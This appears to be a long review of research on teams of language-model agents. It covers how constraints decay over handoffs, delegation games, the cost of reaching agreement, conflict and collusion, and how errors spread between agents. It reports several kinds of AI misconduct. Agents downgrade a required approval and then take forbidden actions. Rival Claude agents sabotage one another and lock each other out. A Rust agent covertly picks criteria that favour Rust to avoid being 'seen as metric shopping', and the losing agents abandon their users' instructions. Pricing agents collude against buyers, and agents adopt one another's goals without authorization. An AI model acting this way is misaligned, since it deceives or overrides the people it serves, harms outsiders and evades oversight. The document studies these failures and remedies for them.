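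Most designers of language-model teams state the objective in words instead of training for it. If every agent receives the same text, they at least start out with the same goal. In many teams, though, an agent sees only the brief that another agent wrote for it, and it may delegate part of its job in turn. Suppose a person says that nothing may be deleted without approval, and each handoff preserves this constraint with probability 0.95. The chance that it survives ten handoffs is

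$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula to the share of a principal's intent that gets lost. If 3% is lost at each handoff, 14.1% is lost after five handoffs and 26.3% after ten. The paper describes a remedy in which no agent passes on more authority than it received. This limits what an agent can do once the intent is lost, but it doesn't prevent the loss.

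The formula assumes that every handoff is equally risky, that the outcome of one doesn't affect the next, and that nobody restores what an earlier agent dropped. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) provides data for checking the formula. Agents passed a work brief containing twelve facts, such as who was responsible for what, through six handoffs. Each agent saw only the previous agent's message and had to reissue the whole brief in a set format. The table compares the share of facts that survived with the share the formula predicts from the first handoff.

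| Model and message format | After one handoff | After six, predicted | After six, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, list of labelled values | 97% | 85% | 97% |
| Weak model, JSON with fixed headings | 80% | 26% | 75% |
| Weak model, prose with an instruction to keep every fact | 96% | 79% | 82% |

The formula works quite well for the weak model's prose. In the other two cases, nearly all the loss happened when the first agent converted the brief into a rigid format, and later agents copied the result with little trouble. With the strong model, at least 97% of the facts survived six handoffs in every format. The weak model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, kept 61% to 82%. Agents rarely repaired errors. When Zeng replaced a name with a wrong one halfway along the weak model's chains, the wrong name reached the end of 83% to 100% of them, depending on the format, but nothing else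 in the brief would have revealed the right name.

These agents only had to copy, and facts such as names or deadlines are easy to copy. Other parts of an instruction are more easily lost or changed. *EAIR* (2026) tested agents on company work in which a manager's tentative decision passed through several summaries and records before it reached an email to a customer. In 137 of 146 cases, the first summary dropped the words that marked the decision as tentative. The scope of the decision, by contrast, changed in at most 3.3% of cases at any step. When the decision's status changed, the change most often began in the customer record, where a field allowed only four values. Later steps caught some of the errors, and 60 of the 96 runs that showed signs of drift were stopped before anything false reached the customer.

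So no single survival rate applies to everything in a message. A message can even keep mentioning a constraint that no longer restricts what agents do. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) gives the example of an order not to delete files outside the login code, which turns into an order to clean up irrelevant files. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of loss in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. In one of their tasks, a summary needs a security review before anyone may send it outside the company. A reviewing agent notices that the approval is missing. In the handoff, the approval is then described as a formality that someone can complete later, and the next agent acknowledges that it is missing but asks to send the summary anyway.

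Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 such episodes, each starting with a reviewer that had correctly identified the obstacle. The obstacle always survived when the handoff carried it forward directly, and no agent took a forbidden action. When the handoff left responsibility for the obstacle to someone else, the obstacle lost its force in 76.7% of cases, and the next agent took a forbidden action in 60.8%. Compression over several simulated stages removed its force in 97.2% of cases but led to a forbidden action in only 31.9%, so counting only forbidden actions would miss most of these losses. Sun and colleagues chose these kinds of handoff because they seemed likely to weaken constraints, and a single model response simulated all the stages of compression. The percentages therefore don't measure the loss rate per handoff in ordinary use.

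Sun and colleagues replayed 64 damaged handoffs, each with two executing agents. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero once the handoff again stated that work must stop, what was missing, who could resolve it and what to do meanwhile. In a related test with new handoffs, a stop label alone had the same effect on actions, while naming the missing approval without the label helped very little.

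Another repair is to let later agents read the original instruction. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) had language models solve mathematics problems in four steps, each of which normally received only the previous step's output. The small model gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of the problems this way and 55.5% when every step could also see the original problem. A single call to the same model solved 79.5%, so dividing the work still lowered accuracy. As a control on a different set of problems, Bu and colleagues added text of similar length without the problem's content, and it didn't help.

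It also matters which agent sees the original problem. In a pipeline where the second handoff lost the most information, showing the problem to every step raised gemma-3-12B's score by 25.0 percentage points. Showing it only to the step after that handoff raised the score by 23.5 points, while showing it only to the step before lowered the score by 2.5. All seven models in this test did better when the problem was shown after the loss than before it. None of the models in the study had more than 24 billion parameters, but an orchestrator can easily apply the principle by attaching the person's original words to each brief.

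Even an agent that has the full instruction may put its own role first. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes verifying agents that are given the same goal as the rest of the team but reject work that already meets it, because their role is to admit only answers that are beyond doubt.

### A common goal in the AI Village

The AI Village is a long-running project in which agents receive a common goal and work on it for one to three weeks. AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI agents can do, started it with four agents running for two hours a day. By 2026, it had 27 agents running for eight hours a day, each with its own virtual computer, a memory file and access to a group chat. Their goals have included opening merchandise stores and reducing global poverty.

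Kozobarich (2026) followed the project as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. After every 40 actions, an agent has to decide what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarizes it and continues from the summary. So even an agent that never delegates keeps handing off work to its later self.

Kozobarich found that conclusions survived and doubts disappeared, as in the tests on company work. An agent might write in a note that it had checked a document thoroughly when the check was incomplete. Within a session, the agent could compare the note with its log of actions and often noticed the mistake. After several summaries, only the conclusion remained, and other agents could build on it. One agent, running DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote about reading its own notes the next day: "I will act as though the compression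 is lossless."

The agents tried to solve this by writing handoff notes, guides for newcomers and lists of lessons learned, but they failed to point new agents to the guides and learned the same lessons again. They can search the project's whole history but rarely do. This suggests that storing the objective and the decisions isn't enough, and that the system should show them to each agent when it needs them. The Village has no control group, though, so we can't tell how much such a system would have helped.

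### Joint intentions and shared plans

People on a team usually expect more of one another than that everyone has read the same instructions. If one of them finds out that the job is impossible, the others expect to hear about it. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque set out what this kind of commitment involves in their theory of joint intentions, around 1990. In simplified form, the members of a team are jointly committed to a goal if

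- they mutually believe that they haven't reached it yet;
- they mutually believe that all of them want to reach it;
- they mutually believe that each will stay committed until they all mutually believe that they have reached the goal, that it is impossible, or that the reason for pursuing it no longer holds.

Under the last condition, an agent that privately discovers that the goal is met, impossible or pointless may stop working toward it, but must then tell the rest of the team. Suppose ten agents are trying to repair a program, and one finds that the fault lies in a component none of them can change. An agent that cared only about its own part would stop without telling the others, and they would carry on.

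Mutual belief has the same infinite levels as common knowledge, so practical systems use something weaker. In STEAM, a system for teams of software agents that Milind Tambe presented in 1997, an agent weighs the downside of sending a message against the expected harm of leaving the others uninformed. If the message would take each of nine teammates 200 tokens to read, and each would waste 50,000 tokens without the information, it is worth sending as long as there is more than a 0.4% chance that they don't already know.

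The theory of joint intentions explains why a team sticks to its goal, but not how it divides the work. Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus addressed the division of work in their theory of shared plans, whose developed form appeared in 1996. When a group has a complete shared plan, its members agree on the steps, and some member or subgroup intends to carry out each one. The others believe that this member or subgroup can do it, but don't need to know how. A shared plan can also be partial, as most are at the start, as long as the group is committed to completing it.

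Grosz and Kraus distinguish intending *to* do something from intending *that* something be true. Case can't intend to write the option for descending order, because that is Order's job, but it can intend that Order's request be met. It would then avoid edits that interfere with Order's work and help where it could. The coding pairs in ParallACT came closest to this when each agent also had its partner's request.

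The theories define a commitment, but they don't make an agent keep one. A language-model agent may forget or ignore its promise, as some agents in *CooperBench* did. A designer can make some commitments less dependent on memory, for example with a program that lists the promised changes and checks the code for each one before the merge. The duty to report that a goal is impossible is harder to support this way, because an agent first has to notice that the goal is impossible. Published training methods don't yet solve this problem. As of May 2026, Zhang found no method in the collection that explicitly trained a team to decide when to stop.

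### Training agents to work together

*Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, predicts that agents will learn to coordinate through training instead of relying on hand-written prompts. At the time, designers often used a prompt to fix the agents' roles, and in Anthropic's research system the prompt even set how many agents to start. Epoch AI compares such prompts to the phrase "let's think step by step", which people added to their questions until training made it unnecessary. A trained model could decide how many agents a task needs and how to divide the work, using information that designers don't have in advance.

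The prediction has held up so far. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot trained an orchestrator to create its own subagents. The announcement of Kimi K2.5 puts the limit at 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and kept the subagents' models fixed. The report gives credit assignment as one reason, since whether the final answer is right or wrong doesn't show how well each subagent did its job. With the subagents fixed, the training program treats their results as part of the orchestrator's environment. The team therefore doesn't learn a shared objective, because only the orchestrator learns.

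The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The main part, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures how well the task went. With this part alone, the orchestrator might do everything itself and never learn to use subagents, which the report calls serial collapse. The term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ therefore rewards it for creating subagents. But an orchestrator could collect that reward by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards completed subtasks. Moonshot reduced both weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, to zero over training so that only the task result counted by the end.

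Moonshot also limited the number of critical steps, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents that need 4, 6 and 20 steps, and then one more step to finish. That makes 1 + 20 + 1 = 22 critical steps. Splitting the longest job evenly between two subagents reduces the number to 12, but adding idle subagents doesn't reduce it.

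Running more subagents in parallel doesn't always make a team faster. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested models as orchestrators and found that Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Zhang points out that Moonshot hasn't published enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

Training can also teach agents behavior that nobody intended. In August 2026, Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, described the risks on its behalf in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. If training rewards each agent for its apparent contribution, agents may learn to claim credit for others' work, or to hide how they did their own so that nobody can take it over. If training rewards all agents equally, an agent can free-ride on the rest.

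In the two-site example, an agent could raise its reward by claiming credit. Suppose agent 1 locks site A so that agent 2 can't work there. The team still earns 20. A grader who estimates contributions by deleting agent 1's work from the record finds nobody else working at site A, and raises agent 1's difference reward from 0 to 10. Running the task again from the beginning without agent 1 would correct the error, because agent 2 would then cover site A, but graders would like to avoid that much computation. Anderson doubts that having another language model watch for such behaviour would solve the problem, since agents would still gain by doing it less visibly. He predicts this behaviour from the agents' incentives and cites no experiment that has measured it in trained teams.

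There is more evidence for over-deference, where agents too readily give up their own task for one that other agents suggest. A subagent has to accept work from its orchestrator, so training rewards it for doing what another agent asks. It can learn to defer to agents with no authority over it as well. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that subagent training helped cause such deference in its models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents with separate tasks adopted goals from one another, and traces their unauthorized communication to multi-agent training on other tasks.

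This is OpenAI's interpretation of its own training runs, not the result of an experiment that trained the same model with and without subagent tasks. Anderson notes that agents from Anthropic also coordinated without permission, in a less serious case. He thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way but says this is unconfirmed. If it doesn't, subagent training can't be the only cause of this coordination.

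## When agents answer to different people or hold conflicting goals

No single designer can give a shared objective to agents that work for different people, such as rival shops' pricing agents or self-driving cars on a public road. Each agent is supposed to serve its own principal, but the result for each principal depends on what all the agents do.

We can draw such a group by adding the principals to the network. A vertical link joins each principal to the agent that acts for them, and a horizontal link joins agents whose actions affect each other. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) calls failures along the vertical links control problems and failures along the horizontal links cooperation problems. Case and Order had only a cooperation problem, and their developers' requests could both fit in one program, but many principals want things that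 can't all happen.

### Delegation games

Sourbut and colleagues describe such a group as a delegation game

$$D = (S, u, \hat{u})$$

where S contains the possible combinations of the agents' actions, u gives the agents' payoffs and û the principals' payoffs. Each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. The two sets of payoffs can differ because an agent may not want quite what its principal wants.

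In one example, two self-driving cars each carry one passenger and choose between the autobahn (A) and a beachfront road (B). Both cars prefer the autobahn but lose time if they take the same road. The first passenger would rather see the beach.

| Routes of cars 1 and 2 | Car 1 | Car 2 | Passenger 1 | Passenger 2 | Passengers' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| A, B | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
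| B, A | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| B, B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Each car does better by taking the autobahn, whatever the other car does, so both take it, and the passengers get half of what they could have had.

Suppose the cars learn to cooperate perfectly and maximize their own total. They then take different roads, but it makes no difference to them which car gets the autobahn, since their total is 8 either way. The passengers get 10 in one case and only 6 in the other.

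Suppose instead that each car's goals match its passenger's exactly, but the cars don't cooperate. If car 1 is on the autobahn and car 2 is on the beachfront road, neither passenger gains when only their own car changes its route. The cars can therefore stay on these routes, with a total of 6, even though switching both would raise it to 10.

In other games, no good outcome is stable, even when the agents are perfectly aligned. Suppose two agents each get 0.99 if both hold back and 0.01 if both act selfishly. If only one acts selfishly, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. Acting selfishly is better for each agent whatever the other does, so both end up with 0.01. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Sourbut and colleagues use one to prove that principals can lose almost everything even when every agent is perfectly aligned and perfectly rational.

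Language-model agents can have similar problems. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. Without another way to coordinate, the agents flooded the system with requests to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

### Four measures

Sourbut and colleagues divide both control and cooperation into alignment, which concerns the agents' goals, and capability, which concerns how well the agents pursue them. Each measure runs from 0 to 1.

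| | One agent and its principal | All the agents together |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | How closely the agent's preferences match the principal's | How closely each agent's preferences match the group's total |
| Capability | How close the agent comes to its best reply to the others | How much the agents improve on acting separately |

*Individual alignment.* Doubling all of an agent's payoffs doesn't change what it prefers, so the payoffs need a common scale before anyone can compare them. Let $u^i_\nu$ and $\hat{u}^i_\nu$ be the rescaled payoffs of agent i and its principal, and let m measure the distance between them. Then

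$$IA^i = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\, m(\hat{u}^i_\nu - u^i_\nu)$$

For the cars, m can be the largest gap between a car's payoff and its passenger's in any of the four outcomes. Rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, car 1's payoffs are 0, 1, −1/3 and −1, in the order of the table, and its passenger's are −1, 0, 1 and 0. The largest gap is 4/3, in the outcome where car 1 takes the beachfront road and car 2 the autobahn. Car 1 therefore has an alignment of 1/3. Car 2 is much better aligned with its passenger, at 5/6.

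*Collective alignment* compares each agent with an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's total, and gives more weight to agents with stronger preferences. The cars score 1/3 because each wants the autobahn to itself.

An agent's *individual capability* is how far up its attainable range it gets, given what the others do. When car 2 is on the autobahn, car 1 can get between 2 and 3. If car 1 takes the autobahn nine times out of ten, it averages 2.9, which is nine-tenths of the way from 2 to 3, so its capability is 0.9.

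*Collective capability* is the share of the gap that agents close between the worst Nash equilibrium, where each agent looks after itself, and the best total they could reach. If the cars make no individual mistakes, they get 6 in that equilibrium and could get 8, so cars that reach 7 have a collective capability of 0.5. The score is the same whether they get there by talking, following a norm or making binding promises.

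A high score on one measure implies nothing about the others. Sourbut and colleagues prove that every combination of values can occur.

### How much the principals can lose

Their main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best possible average:

$$\hat{w}_\star - \hat{w}(\sigma) \le \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat{m}^i(1 - IA^i) + r^*\big[(w_0 - w_\epsilon) + (1 - CC)(w_\star - w_0)\big] + R(\sigma)$$

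The sum on the right is the loss from misaligned agents, where $\hat{m}^i$ is the strength of principal i's preferences, n is the number of principals, and K is a constant that depends on how m measures distance. The square brackets contain the loss from weak capabilities. Here $w_\star$ is the agents' best possible average payoff, $w_0$ is their average in the worst equilibrium, and $w_\epsilon$ is the lower average they may get if they also make individual mistakes. CC is collective capability, and $r^*$ converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' units.

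The remainder R arises because agents may weight their principals' interests wrongly when they compromise. Suppose two assistants must agree on a meeting time. The first principal values a morning meeting at 1 and an afternoon meeting at 0, while the second values them at 0 and 3. Both assistants rank the times as their principals do, but the first assistant's payoffs are ten times as large as its principal's. The assistants therefore compare 10 with 3 and choose the morning, although the afternoon would have been better for the principals overall. So even perfectly aligned and capable agents guarantee only that no principal could do better without another doing worse.

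With both cars on the autobahn, the theorem limits the passengers' average loss to about 3.67, of which 2.33 comes from misalignment, 1 from poor cooperation and 0.33 from the remainder. The actual loss is 2.5. Even the worst outcome in the table has an average loss of only 3.5, so the theorem doesn't rule out any outcome in this game. It is more useful when the agents are already well aligned and capable.

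Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games with about ten outcomes and varied one measure at a time while keeping the others at 0.9. The principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to the ease of coordinating in such small games. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from limited observations. Estimating capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved, which may never become clear if they always perform equally well.

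### Agreement among N agents on M objectives

In a delegation game, preferences stay fixed. Alternatively, people and agents could exchange information until they agree on how good each possible result would be. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) calculates how much communication this takes for N agents, some of them human, and M objectives.

Each objective j has a finite set of possible states and a function $f_j$ that gives every state a score between 0 and 1. For example, $f_j$ might measure how safe a program is, and the states might describe all the faults it could have. The agents start with their own probabilities for the states and their own private knowledge. They have reached agreement when, for every pair of agents i and k and every objective j,

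$$\Pr\big(\,|E_i[f_j] - E_k[f_j]| \le \varepsilon_j\,\big) > 1 - \delta_j$$

Here $E_i[f_j]$ is agent i's estimate of the score after the conversation. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, any two agents' estimates of the program's safety must be within 0.05 of each other with probability above 99%.

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, illustrates the conversation using a human, Alice, and a robot, Rob. Alice tells Rob her current estimate. Rob rules out every state in which she would have given a different number, updates his own estimate and sends it back, and Alice does the same. If Alice would say 0.9 after seeing the tests pass and 0.3 after seeing them fail, Rob learns from "0.9" that they passed.

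If Alice and Rob started with the same probabilities, the number of messages they needed would not depend on the number of states, a result Nayebi credits to Scott Aaronson. But a person and an AI system can't be assumed to start with the same probabilities for every task, and even two people rarely do. Without that assumption, the number of messages rises. In the table, ν is the distance between the agents' starting probabilities and D is the number of states. The entries omit constant factors.

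| Situation | Communication |
|---|---|
| Any method | At least M N² log(1/ε) bits |
| Methods that don't leave beliefs further apart than they began | At least M N² (ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Agents first construct common probabilities, and no message changes beliefs too abruptly | At least M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Nayebi's algorithm, with unlimited computing power | At most M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |

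Doubling the number of objectives doubles the minimum, while doubling the number of agents quadruples it. With five objectives, M N² is 500 for ten agents and 2,000 for twenty. Greater precision adds little to the minimum, since reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles log(1/ε). The number of states can matter far more, since a task with 30 yes-or-no features has more than a billion states.

The N⁷ in the last row depends partly on the shape of the network. Every pair of agents has to agree, so the algorithm divides the permitted failure probability among about N² pairs. Each pair's share enters the formula squared, which gives N⁴. The number of agents contributes another factor of N, and the square of the distance information has to travel contributes the remaining N². Nayebi assumes the worst case, a ring, where this distance grows with N. In a star, the distance stays the same however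 many agents there are, so the same argument gives N⁵.

Agents with limited computing power have to estimate one another's beliefs by sampling. Nayebi proves an upper bound on the time one particular algorithm needs to do this, and the bound grows exponentially with the number of states. Even for two agents with the same starting probabilities, one objective and very loose tolerances, the bound is a number with about 19 trillion digits. Another algorithm might be much faster, but Nayebi also proves that some cases require exponential time for algorithms of the same sampling type, because an agent may need a huge number of samples to come across a rare state.

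### Do real agents resemble the ideal ones?

The results in the table assume that agents reason perfectly and report honestly, that their messages always arrive, and that it is common knowledge which states each agent can tell apart. Nayebi chose these assumptions deliberately, because if agreement is hard even for ideal agents, it should be no easier for real ones, which reason imperfectly and sometimes mislead each other.

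This argument holds for the hardest cases, but the lower bounds prove only that *some* objectives and starting beliefs require this much communication, and real tasks may be easier. Copies of the same language model probably start with similar beliefs, which would make ν small and largely remove the term with D. Real groups also rarely need every pair to agree on everything, since they can put one member in charge of a decision or take a vote. Nayebi likewise recommends settling on a short list of values, delegating where possible, and checking the most dangerous situations instead of trying to cover them all.

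A more serious limitation here is that the agents agree only about estimates and may still disagree about what to do. Three agents could agree exactly on how fast and reliable a program would be in each of three languages, yet each could have instructions to use a different one.

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, measure this kind of conflict directly. Their score is the probability that two agents picked at random have incompatible goals in a particular area. If all the goals exclude one another, it is

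$$\frac{\sum_{g<g'} 2\,|A_g|\,|A_{g'}|}{|A|\,(|A|-1)}$$

where |A| is the number of agents and $|A_g|$ the number with goal g. Three agents with three different goals score 1. If 300 agents are split evenly among the same goals, the score is about 0.67, because two randomly chosen agents sometimes want the same thing.

The score can also account for partial conflicts and for how much each agent cares. In an example with a shopper, a shop and its recommendation system, Kierans and colleagues calculate scores of 0.09 for groceries and 0.42 for household goods, where the system encourages impulse purchases the shopper regrets. They chose the inputs by hand, so the example illustrates the method rather than measuring a real shop. The score doesn't predict how agents will respond to a conflict.

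### Three agents, one program, three languages

Anthropic's August 2026 report includes an experiment in which the agents' goals conflicted as much as this score allows. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, either Go, Rust or TypeScript. All three had access to the machine where the program ran, and at first none knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model, after seeing similar behaviour in real use.

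All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage the others' work and to protect their own. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- *Force.* One agent shut the others out.
- *Passivity.* All but one of the agents refused to take part any longer.
- *Truce.* All the agents agreed on a resolution, for example to stand down.
- *Not settled.* The conflict was still going on when time ran out.

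With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. All three models had the same conflicting instructions, so the conflict between their goals can't explain the difference.

Anthropic suspects that the older models didn't consider what the other agents were trying to do. But in many of the truces, the agents realized that their rivals had different instructions and weren't hostile. They undid the damage, left written apologies and asked a human to step in.

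But the 98% describes only how the episodes ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force and then reversed its actions. Someone who depended on the program would care about the period before the reversal as well as the final agreement. Anthropic notes that models that are better at carrying out tasks can also resort to force more quickly.

### What a truce can cost the users

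In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents settled which language to use with a contest, comparing how well the program performed in each. The winner kept its version. In one case, the Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust. Its reasoning included a reminder to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded gracefully and abandoned their users' instructions.

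The program could be written in only one language, so at least two users would be disappointed. None of the users had agreed to a contest, let alone to its criteria. Suppose Go was worth 10 to the user who wanted it, whose staff know no other language, while Rust and TypeScript were worth 4 each to the users who wanted them. A speed test might still favour Rust, giving the users a total of 4 instead of 10. In delegation-game terms, the agents cooperated better, but two of them stopped serving their principals.

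An agent that reports the conflict and waits leaves this choice to the people involved. Anthropic's count of truces includes both kinds of ending, so even a 98% rate doesn't show how often the agents protected their users' interests. A truce is still clearly better than an endless fight, which can leave all three users without a working program.

### Sellers who coordinate against buyers

In the contest, the agents reached an agreement that left their own principals worse off. Agents can also serve their principals well by coordinating in ways that harm outsiders.

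Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product in a Bertrand game, the standard model of price competition. Each agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the group had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without any direct communication, they still colluded by using a public list of offers as a channel, matching one another's prices to the penny.

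Sellers can earn more by keeping prices high than by undercutting each other, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose four sellers, each with costs of 10 per unit, serve buyers who want 100 units per round, pay at most 20 per unit and always choose the cheapest offer. If every seller charges 20, each sells 25 units and makes a profit of 250 per round. A seller that charges 19.99 gets all the buyers and makes 999 that round, but if the others then cut their prices to 10 permanently, it makes nothing in later rounds. Four rounds at the high price would earn it 1,000, so undercutting doesn't pay if at least four rounds remain, including the current one. With eight sellers, each makes only 125 per round at the high price, so at least eight rounds must remain for undercutting not to pay.

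The sellers' owners gain 1,000 per round from this arrangement, all of it from the buyers. In a delegation game where only the owners are principals, this would count as a complete success. Each agent also does what its owner wants, so checking the agents one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem.

Agents don't always sustain such arrangements. When Anthropic let them talk during a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all settled on the same strategy and then stopped cooperating at the same moment, which reduced everyone's rewards. Price-fixing has also appeared outside Anthropic's game. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels in a test where models try to make as much money as possible, though less than earlier models did. The model also performed much worse on the test's main version than earlier Opus and Sonnet models.

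### Preventing both conflict and collusion

The skills that help agents settle conflicts also help them collude. In both cases, agents have to work out what the others want, find terms that all of them will accept, and keep to those terms. Training agents to get along could therefore reduce conflict but make collusion easier. Blocking communication between agents is also a poor remedy, because agents with conflicting instructions would find it harder to explain themselves, while sellers could still collude by following one another's public prices.

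Security practitioners mostly propose limits on what agents can do. In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, the researcher Jeremiah Fowler of Black Hills Information Security recommends giving agents only the permissions their task requires, having a person approve sensitive actions, logging which instructions led to a decision, and giving people a way to shut agents down. Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, calls conflict a foreseeable result of giving autonomous systems competing objectives and the means to act on them. These are expert opinions that nobody tested in the experiment, but the advice on permissions fits it well, because if only one agent at a time could have replaced the program, the others would have had to ask.

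Limiting permissions does much less to prevent collusion, because a seller can collude using only the power to set its own price. Logs would show an explicit agreement like the one in the private channel, but two agents that collude by matching each other's public prices may leave no evidence in their messages.

Anthropic puts more weight on the agents' dispositions and the institutions around them. It suggests training environments with social pressures like those that shaped human cooperation, and new versions of institutions, such as reputation, for agents that can copy themselves. For groups whose members all make the same choices, it suggests a central forum where agents could agree on common practices, though it expects the results to depend on the agents' motivations. A forum could have helped the three programmers discover their conflict early. Sellers could also use one to agree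 on prices, and a good reputation among them might only mean that an agent never undercuts the others.

It therefore matters who is affected by an agreement and whether they have a say in it. The three programmers could be allowed to agree on a temporary halt but required to leave the choice of language to their users. Rules could forbid sellers from agreeing on prices, and someone acting for the buyers could compare prices with costs. If four sellers each pay 10 and charge 20 round after round, that is a reason to investigate even if they have never exchanged a message.

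## How faults and bad conduct spread from agent to agent

The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game kept prices high by copying one another's public offers. Agents can pick up errors and forbidden shortcuts from one another in the same way, through the channels they use to work together.

### A simple spreading model

If each affected agent sends its output to d others, and each of those adopts the fault with probability β, then one affected agent affects βd others on average. Early in the spread, each round tends to be larger than the last if βd is above 1, but if βd is below 1, the fault eventually dies out.

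The table shows the average number of newly affected agents in each round when one agent starts with a fault and β is 0.3. The total includes the first agent.

| Network | βd | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, d = 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 2.5 |
| Dense, d = 10 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 | Grows until few unaffected agents remain |
| Dense, with a checking agent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 10 |

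The checking agent in the last row reads every message and stops 70% of the faulty ones, which lowers β from 0.3 to 0.09. In this network it has to stop more than two thirds of the faulty messages to bring βd below 1. If half of all messages bypass it, βd is 1.95 and the fault still spreads.

A short chain can be unsafe even when βd is below 1. Each agent in a chain has only one successor (d = 1), so βd can't exceed 1, but if a fault has a 0.9 probability (β) of surviving each handoff, it has a 66% chance of surviving four.

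Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, use a fuller model in which agents can also drop an error:

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \big(1-s_i(t)\big)\Big[1-\prod_j \big(1-\beta\, a_{ij}\, s_j(t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $s_i(t)$ is the probability that agent i holds the error in round t, δ is the chance that it drops the error in a round, and $a_{ij}$ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output. The product is the probability that none of its neighbours passes the error on. Early growth requires

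$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

where ρ(A), the spectral radius, is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of the matrix of links. If every agent has d links, ρ(A) equals d, and if affected agents always drop the error after one round, δ is 1 and the condition is βd > 1 again.

A hub also raises the spectral radius. For twenty agents with two-way links, the radius is just under 2 in a line, about 4.4 in a star and 19 when every agent is linked to every other. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, an error would die out in the line but grow in the star, although both have 19 links.

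Xie and colleagues fitted this model to runs with four network topologies. The recovery rate, δ, was between 0 and 0.025, so agents almost never dropped an error by themselves. The decentralized network had the lowest transmission rate, β, at 0.37, but the error still reached 98% of its agents because each received it from several others.

The researchers also planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent in each of six common frameworks. In five of them, every agent ended up relying on it, even in some teams with a reviewer, because a reviewer can't stop an error it accepts as true. Xie and colleagues therefore built a program that splits each message into individual claims and checks them against claims it has already confirmed. It sends contradicted claims back to the agent that made them and, depending on its settings, looks for outside evidence on uncertain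 ones. The program kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

### What goes wrong without a planted error

Planting errors shows how far a fault can spread, but not which faults teams of agents produce on their own. The best-known classification of such faults is in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri and colleagues (2025), who studied more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks and identified 14 failure modes in three groups. Annotators who applied the categories independently reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

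| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps, losing the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Ignoring another agent's input, failing to ask for clarification |
| Verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early, approving a wrong result |

The first two groups add up to 76.5%, slightly less than the 79% that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite. Cemri and colleagues made two design changes to the systems that raised success by 9.4% and 15.6%, but many failures remained.

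The models in the study, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and CodeLlama, are now very old, so the shares may not hold for current teams. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones, which can reveal differences that a count of failure modes in failed runs alone can't. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Repeated steps appeared in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, so they probably do much less harm than their frequency suggests.

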